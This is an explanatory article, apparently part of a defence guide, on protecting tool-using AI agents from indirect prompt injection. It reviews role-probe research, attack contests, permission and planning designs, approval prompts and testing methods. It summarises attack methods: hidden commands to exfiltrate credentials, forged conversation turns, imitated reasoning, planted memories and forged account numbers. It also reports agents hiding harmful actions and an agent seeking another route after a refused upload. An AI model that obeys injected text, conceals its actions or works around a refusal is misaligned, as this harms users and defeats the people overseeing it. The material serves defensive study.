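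## What role labels and model training achieve

A gateway can track where text came from, but whether an instruction in the venue's email is followed still depends on the model. Companies train their models to follow or ignore an instruction based on the role of the message it appears in. If this training were fully reliable, correct labels would be enough to stop most prompt injection, and many of the gateway's other defenses would only be backups.

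### How a model learns to rank instructions

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an explicit instruction hierarchy. Trainers build conversations in which instructions from different roles conflict, and reward the model for following the one with more authority. If a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains a command, the model should write the same summary it would have written without the command.

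In a harmless example on OpenAI's alignment blog, a developer has told a chatbot to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. A response complies only if it contains exactly one haiku. Another model grades the response using a short note on what counts as compliance. Tool output, such as an email, is harder to train on because the model being trained has to use the information in it without following its instructions.

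OpenAI's written rules have ranked outside text lowest from the start. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the 2024 version, quotes a rule that quoted text and tool outputs are untrusted data, not instructions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* gives the 2025 ranking as platform (OpenAI's own rules), developer, user and guideline (weak defaults), with untrusted data ignored by default. Within a level, explicit instructions take priority over implicit ones, and then later ones over earlier ones. A forged user message near the end of the history could therefore override Ana's real request, even if the model applied the rules perfectly.

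Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged", so tool output presumably still has no authority of its own. The new version lists manipulation by third parties among the main sources of risk. It also tells the model not to get around a restriction by delegating the work.

A new subsection on context explains, according to Newsroom America, how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people want. This approach is sensible, but it also lets a planted memory influence the model even if the memory contains no instruction.

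KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Measuring who the model thinks is speaking

When a model obeys a command in a web page, it may have mistaken the command for the user's, or it may have recognised it as part of the page and obeyed anyway. The model's output doesn't show which happened. In a paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Ye and colleagues tried to tell which by examining the model's internal state.

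Researchers built role probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the numbers a model computes as it processes each token. A probe estimates how strongly the model represents that token as system text, user text, its own reasoning, an assistant reply or tool output.

Labels and style normally go together. User messages, for example, tend to sound like questions and requests, so a probe trained on ordinary conversations could learn to recognise questions instead of the user label. Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of ordinary web text and put each one under all five labels without changing the wording. They also added filler text so that a passage's position wouldn't reveal its label. The probe could then learn only what the label itself changed inside the model.

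The probes worked on real conversations, which they had never seen in training, and kept working when the researchers removed the labels. In one conversation about gardening, the probe scored the model's reasoning as reasoning at 85 percent on average with the correct label, 83 percent with no label and 85 percent with a false user label. Since the probe had learned only from labels, this suggests that the model represents "labelled as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in much the same way.

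To imitate an injection through a tool, the researchers relabelled all the text in 200 conversations as tool output. If labels determined how the model interpreted text, the users' messages would have registered as almost entirely tool output.

| Model | Registers as user, correct label | Registers as user, tool label | Registers as tool, tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
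| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The label had even less effect on text in the assistant's style, which registered as assistant text at 85 to 98 percent under the tool label. An email that imitates one of the assistant's earlier replies could therefore have some of the effect of a forged turn, even when the gateway has labelled it correctly.

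In gpt-oss-20b, the position of a system message mattered more than its style. Unlabelled text at the beginning registered almost entirely as system text, while a correctly labelled system prompt placed 100 tokens later registered as system text at only about 5 percent. Ye and colleagues tested this on only one model, and providers that accept system messages mid-conversation may have trained theirs differently.

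### From confusion to stolen files

The researchers next tested whether these measurements predict what an agent does. They hid a command in Wikipedia pages to upload a file of credentials, and asked an agent to summarise the pages. The command never changed, but the text around it came in 212 versions. Some attributed the command to the user, some to a tool and some to nobody.

Across 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2 percent of the time when the probe's reading of the command as user text was lowest, and 70 percent of the time when it was highest. The link remained after the researchers accounted for the role stated in the surrounding text. In their regression, each 10-percentage-point rise in the probe's reading nearly doubled the odds of a successful theft.

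In one diagnostic attack, outside text imitated a model's own reasoning. The attack succeeded about 60 percent of the time on average against six models that resisted ordinary jailbreaks almost completely.

Part of this evidence is causal. When the researchers reworded the imitated reasoning but kept its argument, the attack's success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. On gpt-oss-20b, the probe's average reasoning score for the text fell from 79 to 29 percent. Style therefore affects both the probe's score and the model's behavior.

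It is less certain that the model obeys because of the confusion the probe measures. Ye and colleagues never changed a model's internal state directly while keeping the text the same. Rewording an argument could also make it less persuasive for reasons unrelated to roles. A stronger test would shift the internal representation of a hidden command towards "tool" and check whether the agent stopped obeying it.

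All 1,000 attempts also used gpt-oss-20b, which was unusually easy to attack. In a separate test, ordinary hidden commands succeeded 26 percent of the time against it and at most 2 percent against the other models. One of those models, the larger gpt-oss-120b, confused user-style text with real user messages almost as much as gpt-oss-20b did, so a model can misidentify who is speaking and still refuse the command.

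Ye and colleagues attribute such refusals to memorisation, where the model recognises a familiar attack. Their unfamiliar attack succeeded, which supports this. But a model might also refuse because uploading credentials makes no sense in a summarising task, and that judgement could carry over to new attacks.

Labels appear to influence models. Kaya and colleagues found this in tests with customer reviews, and Zhan and colleagues found it in tests with reserved tokens. Even in the table above, the tool label raised the tool reading by 6 to 15 points. However, style often has more influence than labels.

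The probes need access to a model's internals, so Ye and colleagues could use them only on the four open-weight models in the table. They also attacked closed models, including o4-mini and three versions of GPT-5, and rewording weakened the attack on those too. This makes the same mechanism plausible in closed models but doesn't confirm it, because the output alone doesn't show how a model interpreted the text. OpenAI and other providers could run such probes on their own models.

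### A contest with 272,000 attacks

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most extensive public evidence on how well recent models resist these attacks. It draws on a three-week contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with model developers and government institutes from the UK and US. For a share of $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

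Each scenario began with a harmless user request, such as checking for urgent emails. The attacker controlled one piece of outside text and tried to cause a specific harmful action, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read. Participants could see the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to cause.

The success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenClaw's documentation says that an attack counted as successful only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. That rule applied to 32 scenarios, while seven required only the action and two depended only on the agent's response. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the response from 0 to 10 on criteria that included concealment.

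Dziemian and colleagues reported a success rate of 3.2 percent, or 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, including attempts that participants never submitted for judging. Counting only the 67,634 submitted attempts gives 12.8 percent. Both figures are correct, but the published one includes many practice attempts that participants had given up on.

The table shows how much the choice of measure matters for the models at either end of the ranking.

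| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Published success rate, all attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Attempts that caused the harmful action, hidden or not | 1–3% | about 16% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Success rate of 2,679 attacks that had already worked on some model | 2.5% | 45% |

The scenario counts leave out four scenarios from a trial round. The second row is more relevant to Ana than the first, because if her assistant sends a stranger her client list, it can't undo the harm by telling her afterwards.

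Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, because real attackers usually know less about the conversation. They are right about attackers' knowledge, but the rates are averages over novices and experts, so a skilled attacker could exceed them. A real attacker could also continue over several turns, which the contest didn't allow. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning switched off.

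When the researchers reran the 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, those that included fake user or assistant messages were among the three most successful types, with a success rate of around 30 percent. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models in 44 to 81 percent of cases. Attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest.

### Why defences with good scores still fail

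A single contest can't show that models have improved over time, because it tests them all at one moment. But Dziemian and colleagues also ran their collected attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't been in the contest. The attacks succeeded 16 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This looks like progress, though nobody had designed those attacks against the newer model.

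Attackers can adapt to defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tests published defences with attacks tailored to each one. Dziemian and colleagues cite it as evidence that adaptive attacks easily get past defences with reported attack success rates of 0 percent. OpenClaw gives attack success rates above 80 percent against strong defences once the attacker adapts, and Ye and colleagues say that human attackers routinely reach 100 percent.

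These figures don't contradict a rate of 0.5 percent. A static benchmark runs a fixed list of attacks, which the defence's developers may have seen. An adaptive attacker observes what the defence does and changes the attack until it works. The contest falls between the two because participants could adapt, but every failed version counted against the success rate. An attacker who needs 200 attempts to find one that works has a success rate of 0.5 percent, but still has a working attack.

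The definition of success also varies. Nasr and colleagues ran their own human contest with ten models and five defences, in which an entry scored only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. For their main results, they counted only the attacker's task, which is easier to achieve.

The success rate of individual attacks can also differ from a worst-case score. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tested a defence that shows untrusted text to the model as an image. Seven hired experts spent 144 hours attacking it and submitted 2,894 attacks against text or images, of which 386 (13 percent) worked on at least one model. But the study's worst-case score counts a combination of user task and attacker's goal as broken if any known attack breaks it. If ten attacks each break a different one of ten combinations, every attack has a success rate of 10 percent, but the worst-case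 score is 100 percent.

An average over attempts is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but a worst-case score is closer to what a determined attacker can eventually do. Readers of a provider's reported success rate should therefore check how many attempts the attackers had, whether they could adapt, and what counted as a success.

The published contest results cover models from 2025, and newer results will soon replace them. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August. Beam, a model from Reflection, is also taking part in a three-week bounty on indirect injection against agents as companies deploy them. The bounty should give a better picture of real products, which have safeguards beyond the model.

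### Building the role into every token

In an ordinary chat template, the label is a few tokens at the start of a message. A word in the middle of a long email has no label of its own, so the model has to infer from the surrounding text which message the word belongs to. The probes suggest that the model often relies on style instead.

Some researchers have tried to mark every token. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The software can alter the embeddings of all tool output in the same way, so each word of the venue's email has a different embedding from the same word typed by Ana. The email's author can't remove or imitate this mark, because it isn't part of the text. Ye and colleagues cite several designs of this kind from 2025, including ASIDE, which separates instructions from data, and a method by Kariyappa and Suh that adds the signal to the model's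 intermediate layers.

Ye and colleagues didn't test these designs with their probes, but they propose that others do so. Such a test would be useful because a model whose benchmark score improves may only have learned to recognise the benchmark's attacks. If probes classified user-style text under the tool label mostly as tool text, the design would have changed how the model perceives roles.

Labeling every token with its role doesn't guarantee that the model uses the labels. Ye and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues, who found that models trained to separate roles can learn shortcuts, such as relying on a message's position. If the owner's request always comes first in the training examples, a model can get every example right without learning to use the labels. The training data therefore needs examples in which position and style suggest the wrong role.

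Training aimed specifically at prompt injection hasn't solved the problem either. Participants in the contest found successful attacks against all 13 models, including Meta's SecAlign 70B, which is named after a method that trains models to prefer safe responses to injected text.

Even perfect separation would depend on the software assigning the right roles. It wouldn't have helped with the customer reviews that website plugins labeled as system messages or with the group messages in LivePI, and a model could still rely on false information in tool output.

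Only someone who trains the model can add such marks. Ana's colleague can't add them to a hosted model and would have to retrain an open-weight model to add them.

### Choosing a model for Ana's assistant

Her colleague can choose the model, and the contest suggests that this choice matters a great deal. OpenClaw calls it the "first and cheapest layer" of protection and recommends the latest and strongest models for any assistant that has tools or reads untrusted messages. It considers smaller models usually fine for a personal chatbot that has no tools and reads only trusted input.

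This advice fits the results within a model family. Attacks succeeded 0.5 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 1.0 percent against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 percent against the smaller Haiku 4.5. Across families, general ability is a poor guide to how well a model resists attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between the attack success rate and scores on a difficult science test, and with 13 models it could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8 percent against Kimi K2.

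Ana's colleague should therefore compare results on prompt injection itself, preferably for agents that do similar work. A rate of 0.5 percent applies to attacks, not to all emails. Most of Ana's mail isn't hostile, so she might go months without an incident. But someone who wants her client list can keep sending new versions of the same email with almost no effort.

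## Limiting what an injected message can do

Suppose one of those emails works, and Ana's assistant tries to send her client list to a stranger. Only the software that carries out the assistant's tool calls can then stop the list from being sent. OpenClaw advises operators to plan for this by using tool restrictions, approvals and sandboxing to protect anything they couldn't accept losing.

### Permissions that follow the origin of text

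A gateway can tie an agent's permissions to what the agent has read. While a session contains only Ana's words, the agent may spend money or send files. Once it has read a stranger's email, the same actions need her approval, or the gateway refuses them.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two rules that limit what an injected message can do. First, every piece of data carries one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Second, anything the model derives from several pieces takes the strictest of their labels, so it is untrusted if any source is, and only people who may read all the sources may read it.

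- Trusted action: the agent may act if it made the decision without having read untrusted text, and if sensitive details such as the payee are also trusted.
- Permitted flow: the agent may send data, whatever it has read, if every recipient may read that data.

Payments and similar actions must satisfy the first rule. Sending data must satisfy at least one of the two rules, and a simple lookup doesn't have to satisfy either. Suppose the gateway trusts Ana's messages but not Ben's or the venue's, and Ana has marked the floor plan as readable by Ben.

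| Action | While the session holds only Ana's words | After Ben's message and the venue's email |
|---|---|---|
| Search Ana's mail | Allowed | Allowed |
| Send Ben the floor plan | Allowed | Allowed, because Ben may read it |
| Send Ben the client list | Allowed if Ana asks for it | Ana must approve |
| Pay the deposit | Allowed if Ana gives the amount and account | Ana must approve |
| Post the room's price in the group | Not yet known | Ana must approve |

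Ben can get the floor plan without anyone having to ask Ana, and he can't get the client list by persuading the model. The approval request has to go to Ana privately, because Ben could answer it himself if it were posted in the group.

The last row shows the drawback. Ana asked for the price, but it comes from her private mail, which Ben may not read, so even this harmless answer needs her approval. In a group chat this would happen constantly, because a single message from Ben makes the session permanently untrusted.

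FIDES, a system introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), reduces the problem by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's context. It stores the email in a hidden variable, and a second model without tools extracts the price. The main model passes the price on without reading it, so its decision still depends only on Ana's request. The gateway would have to hide Ben's messages in the same way.

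Kolluri and colleagues compared these designs on the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, using OpenAI's o3-mini. They also built Prudentia, an agent that takes the rules into account when planning.

| Agent | Approvals needed across completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Uses labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
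| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Labels therefore save people work compared with asking every time. However, earlier studies reported that task completion fell by up to 30 percent compared with an agent that never has to ask. No attack succeeded in this test, partly because the researchers assumed that a person would stop any harmful action the agent asked about.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document. If a genuine email lists ten jobs, Ana can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if she overlooks an instruction hidden in the email, her endorsement authorizes that instruction too.

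### A filter and a rule check against LivePI

LivePI's attacks succeeded in about 27 percent of cases against GPT-5.3-Codex. Zhao and colleagues then tested a two-layer defence on that model. A filter first searches incoming text for six families of suspicious patterns, such as claims of special authority or hidden text in a web page. A second program then checks each tool call before it runs. It allows the call, sends it to a person for review or blocks it, based on the tool, its arguments, the estimated cost and the session so far. If several rules apply, the program follows the strictest.

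One rule tightens the limits after a session has accessed sensitive resources. It resembles the origin rules but depends on what the session has accessed instead of who wrote the content, so a stranger's email would not trigger it by itself.

With both layers on, no attack reached its goal. The researchers also ran 123 ordinary tasks, in which the agent made 899 tool calls. The defence sent 8 for review and blocked 1, so it interrupted 1 percent of calls. These figures don't measure how many tasks the agent completed correctly.

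The main limit, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, is that they aimed the defence at LivePI's own attacks. They added seven custom rules covering wallets, firewalls, email, sensitive documents, credentials, external sharing and system settings, and several of these match the attackers' goals directly. They don't claim general protection, and they tested the defence with only one model. Their custom rules also didn't cover many of the tools in the ordinary tasks, so they expect more interruptions where an agent handles more sensitive resources.

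An attack sent for review counted as intercepted, so the zero result also depends on a reviewer noticing the attack. The attackers also did not adapt to the defence, and adaptive attacks can succeed where fixed ones fail. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one filter stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let 28 percent through once the attacks adapted.

### Listing what is forbidden or what is permitted

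The rule check allows any call that its rules don't flag, so someone has to anticipate each danger. OpenClaw had a serious flaw of this kind in its own settings.

An OpenClaw agent can have a tool for changing the gateway's configuration. Until version 2026.4.23, the gateway protected sensitive settings with a hand-maintained list of settings the tool could not change. According to *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (GitHub Advisory Database, GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr, 5 May 2026), the configuration gained sensitive settings that the list did not cover. A misled model could then change settings for command execution, network connections, credential forwarding and the operator's policies. The changes survived a restart, so one successful injection could have weakened the gateway for every later session.

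Only the owner's sessions had access to the tool, but that was little protection, because the owner's assistant also reads strangers' emails.

OpenClaw replaced its list of forbidden settings with a list of permitted changes. An agent may now adjust a few prompt and model settings and the rules for when it responds to mentions, and the gateway rejects all other changes. If a programmer forgets to add a new setting to the list, the agent can't change it and someone soon reports the problem, whereas the same mistake with the old list would have left the setting exposed.

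Permitted settings can still cause harm. A misled model might use the remaining prompt settings to leave itself instructions, or make the assistant respond to messages that don't mention it. Lists of permitted items also work better for settings and file recipients than for commands. Ana's colleague can list the few settings an agent may change or the people it may send files to, but not every harmless command a programmer might need.

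### Separating reading from acting

A reader agent with no powerful tools can read untrusted text and pass a summary to a second agent, which can act but never sees the original. OpenClaw recommends this setup for incoming mail and warns that giving each email its own session isn't enough, because each session still has the agent's tools.

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested the idea with hostile emails from a public contest. Of 22,899 different emails, 649 made a single agent running gpt-5-mini send an unauthorised message. When the researchers split the agent in two, only 2 of the 649 worked. None worked when the agent reading the emails also had to fill in a structured form with the sender, subject, summary and tasks. When a single agent used the form, 92 worked.

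The split clearly helped, although some of the 649 might have failed on a second try anyway. The test didn't include attacks designed to survive summarising, and it didn't measure how well the two agents did ordinary work.

The defence that Cheng and Tsao call structural is only partly so. Injected content still reached the summary in 63.7 percent of cases. A program that checked the summaries recorded these leaks without blocking them, so in those cases the second model received some of the attacker's content and didn't act on it. A better attack that reached the second model this way might succeed.

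Narrower forms would help. If Ana's assistant needs only the price and the deadline, the reader can return a number and a date, and neither field has room for an instruction, though the number could still be false. A field for "tasks" is far riskier, because the reader could list a stranger's requests there as things to do.

### What a sandbox contains

A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent's tools can reach. It is most useful against attacks that can work without persuading the model, such as LivePI's code packages.

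A sandbox doesn't limit misuse of whatever is inside it, so *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) advises keeping credentials and private files out. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can make it email data out. Ana's assistant has to search her files and send documents, so a sandbox that permits both would not protect her client list. A single success rate for sandboxing would mean little, because the protection depends on what the operator lets into the sandbox.

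The main drawback of sandboxing is maintenance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as safe but laborious, since each new capability needs configuring.

### Planning before reading

Other designs fix the agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. When Ana asks for the room's price, one model turns her request into a short program that searches the mail, extracts the price and posts it in the group. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email when the program calls for it. Because the first model never sees the email, instructions in the email can't add a step to the program.

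According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, an injection succeeds against such an agent if it causes a call outside the plan or corrupts a value that the plan uses. The fixed plan prevents the first but not the second. If Ana asks the assistant to pay the deposit, the plan is correct even when the account number in the email is the attacker's. CaMeL therefore also records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks this before each tool call.

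*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) extends the idea to assistants with memory. The system saves each result with its trust label and shows the planner only a description of the result. An invoice saved on Monday therefore can't influence Tuesday's plan, and its account number is still labeled untrusted when the agent tries to pay.

These designs stop nearly all tested attacks but complete far fewer tasks. The table combines Girrens and Wang's results with those of two other studies. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, and *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL and DRIFT on 60 open-ended tasks. DRIFT also starts from a plan but can approve changes to it. The AgentDyn rows are for GPT-4o.

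| Design and benchmark | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 | 59 of 97 with SecureClaw's own defence |
| SPA, AgentDojo | 0% | 29.0% | 53.0% without its label checks |
| SPA, tasks over several requests | 0.2% | 35.3% | 62.5% without its label checks |
| CaMeL, AgentDyn | 0% | 0% | 53.3% with no defence |
| DRIFT, AgentDyn | 0.8% | 30.0% | 53.3% with no defence |

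CaMeL's score of 29 tasks may understate what it can do, because the rerun used adapted code, and Li and colleagues describe its original results on AgentDojo as combining strong security with high usefulness. It scored zero on AgentDyn because every task there requires the agent to change its plan after reading something, such as a checkout page that requires logging in first. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such a change. Ana's requests probably fall between the two benchmarks, since the assistant can plan a price lookup in advance but not "sort out the room with the venue".

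The checks on values provide much of CaMeL's protection but also cause much of its loss of usefulness. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns of CaMeL in which 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model with those checks off. With the checks on, every attack failed, but usefulness fell sharply. The hardest cases were tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document's instructions, because the user has then authorised whatever the document contains. Ma and colleagues likewise found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and deferred to the content.

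Newer versions extend planning to other kinds of agent. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents kept up to 57 percent of leading models' performance. The planner writes many branches in advance, but an attacker who controls part of the screen can still influence which branch the agent takes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) studied several cooperating agents and found that protecting each one with CaMeL substantially reduced performance, but that extending the protection across all of them generally reduced it only modestly further.

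### Do people read approval prompts?

Most of these designs send doubtful actions to a person, which helps only if the person checks them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding tool approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That could mean that most commands are safe, so the company also ran an experiment. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

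The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Ana would. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its product. Still, the failure was too large to dismiss easily, and other evidence is consistent with it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do.

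Reducing the number of approval prompts is worthwhile, and *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) needed only 0.75 per ordinary AgentDojo task, with simulated approvers. But Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even before they had seen many prompts. What people are asked to approve may matter more than how often they are asked. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, so they seem to read plans more critically than single commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask users to approve a whole plan instead of each step.

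The prompt shown to Ana should tell her how much money will be sent, to which account, and that the account number came from an email. As with saved memories, the gateway should write the prompt, not the model.

An automatic check can replace many prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. In a separate test by an outside company, no prompt injection succeeded in 720 attempts against any of three Claude models using the classifier. This is weak evidence of the classifier's effect, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average without it. In adversarial tests with Apollo Research, the classifier still missed 7 percent of attacks after improvements.

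Refusal is safer than an approval prompt for the few actions Ana would never want, such as sending the whole client list outside the company. The refusal has to cover every route to the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents look for another way after a refusal, and one interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit. Inside Anthropic, Claude once responded to a failed upload by trying to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier stopped it.

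### When a summary sets the permissions

Summaries other than a reader agent's can also carry an injection further. Some systems, such as Progent, derive an agent's permissions from the user's request. Progent normally does this once per session, which blocks many legitimate later tasks. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) had Progent derive new permissions for each request, which raised the share of later tasks completed from 12 to 68 percent.

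This creates a weakness when the software shortens a long conversation. In all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded in Claude Code and Codex, the software added the summary to the history as a user message. The permission system then treated it as the user's request.

In one test, the user said whom to pay, a planted notice listed a different payment account as ordinary data, and the user later asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions derived from the summary allowed payment to the notice's account in 91 percent of cases when one model wrote the permissions and 59 percent when another did, while permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed it.

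Better summaries can't fully solve this. The leading models often marked injected instructions as suspicious, but rarely a false account number, because it looks like a real one. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any check that sees only text. Let p(real) be the chance that the check accepts an account number from a genuine record, and p(forged) the chance that it accepts one from a forgery. Then

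p(real) − p(forged) ≤ d

where d measures how different genuine and forged records look, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). If d is 0.2, a check that accepts 90 percent of genuine accounts must accept at least 70 percent of forged ones.

Their remedy is to let the agent keep reading the summary but give the permission system only the user's messages, which the software authenticates on arrival and copies word for word. The software also checks that the messages are complete and in order, as with a signed history. If any check fails, the agent isn't allowed to act, so an attacker can block a task but can't widen the permissions. In 40 attacked sessions, no attacker's action succeeded.

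The same precaution would suit a reader agent, whose summary should inform the acting agent but never determine what it is allowed to do. The precaution works only for details that Ana gives herself. If she tells the assistant to pay whatever account is listed in the venue's email, her instruction doesn't include the account number, so someone still has to confirm it with the venue.

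## Testing a deployment and reading its logs

All the controls on Ana's assistant depend on settings that someone can get wrong or an update can change. Her colleague can check them by listing the channels, sending a harmless message through each, confirming that senders can't choose their own role, and running a published set of attacks on an isolated copy.

### Following a harmless message

The list should cover every route by which text reaches the model. Besides chat apps, these include email, attachments, web pages, webhooks, contact cards, saved memories and other agents. To find missing routes, the tester can go through the assistant's tools and ask who could have written the text each one returns.

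He then sends a unique, harmless phrase through each route and searches for it in both the stored transcript and the request that the gateway sends to the model. He checks both because the gateway can add or remove labels before sending the request. The table shows what a complete record would contain.

| Test message | Role | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Ana writes in the group | User | Group chat, Ana's platform ID, owner |
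| Ben writes in the group | User | Group chat, Ben's platform ID, guest |
| The assistant reads an outsider's email | Tool | Mail tool, sender's address |
| The operator adds a note | Assistant | Gateway, operator's login |
| The chat agent writes to the office agent | User | Source session, original requester |

If Ben's message arrives without his ID, the colleague has found a fault without having to trick the model. He should search for the phrases again after the software summarises the session, and again in a new session, since labels can get lost at either point.

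For the third step, the tester uses an account with no special access or, for a website chatbot, an ordinary browser. He submits a harmless message labelled as the assistant's or the system's, and then a copy of the conversation history with one word changed. The server should refuse both or ignore the false parts. To find out whether it did, he has to look at the request sent to the model, because the chatbot's answer may not show that the model received a false message.

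### Running attacks on an isolated copy

To test how the assistant handles hostile text, he can use LivePI, which includes group chats and email, or AgentDojo, which has longer tasks with tools. If a benchmark has no cases for one of Ana's channels, he should report that channel as untested.

The test copy of the deployment should have test accounts, invented files and no working credentials. Its model, prompt, tools and settings should match the original, because a sandbox turned on only for the test would make the deployment look safer than it is. The tester should reset the copy after each case so that a memory planted by one attack doesn't affect the next.

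The assistant's reply is poor evidence of whether an attack worked. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports six cases in which a model pointed out an injected instruction and followed it anyway. An agent may also hide what it did, and most scenarios in the contest that produced Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5 percent result required it to. The colleague should therefore inspect the outbox, files, settings, memory and payments after every run. He should record separately whether the model tried the harmful action and whether the action took effect. For example, if the model tried to send the client list and the gateway refused, he should record a failure by the model even though the permissions worked.

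Testers should count runs that end in an error separately. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise web pages containing real injections. The models followed the injection in 3.9 percent of runs when they received the page as plain text and in 0.2 percent when they received the server's raw response. However, 25.8 percent of the raw-response runs ended in an error because the page was too long for the model, so the lower rate doesn't by itself show that the raw format is safer.

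The test should also include ordinary tasks, since an assistant that refuses everything would get a perfect security score.

### What zero successes can show

Each channel needs its own result, because an average can hide a channel where every attack succeeds. LivePI's overall rates, for example, hid that every attack through group chats succeeded.

Suppose that 50 hostile emails all fail. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50. This equals 5 percent when p is about 5.8 percent:

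(1 − 0.058)^50 ≈ 0.05

The one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is therefore close to 6 percent. For larger tests, dividing 3 by the number of attempts closely approximates the upper bound.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% |

Small tests also give only weak evidence that a change helped. Suppose three of 50 attacks succeed before the colleague rewrites the system prompt and none of 50 succeed afterwards. Even if the new prompt made no difference, all three successes would fall in the first 50 attacks about one time in eight.

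A low rate per attempt offers limited comfort when attempts are cheap. At 0.5 percent, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts is

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

### When attempts aren't independent

Independence means the result of one attempt doesn't change the odds of the next. Suppose the 0.5 percent is an average over 200 different emails, one of which always works while the rest never do. An attacker who picks one at random and sends it 200 times has a 0.5 percent chance of success, while an attacker who sends all 200 is certain to succeed.

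Automated tests can resemble the first attacker. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes an experiment in which two attack tools found 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks against the same small model. Researchers retrained the model on each collection and then tried new attacks on 40 tasks. Attacks hijacked up to 19 tasks in the version trained on the larger collection, compared with 11 in the other. The researchers think this is at least partly because the tools kept reusing a trick in new wording. Ana's colleague may learn little more from fifty rewordings of one trick than from a single attempt, so he should sort the attacks by technique and report how many techniques he tried.

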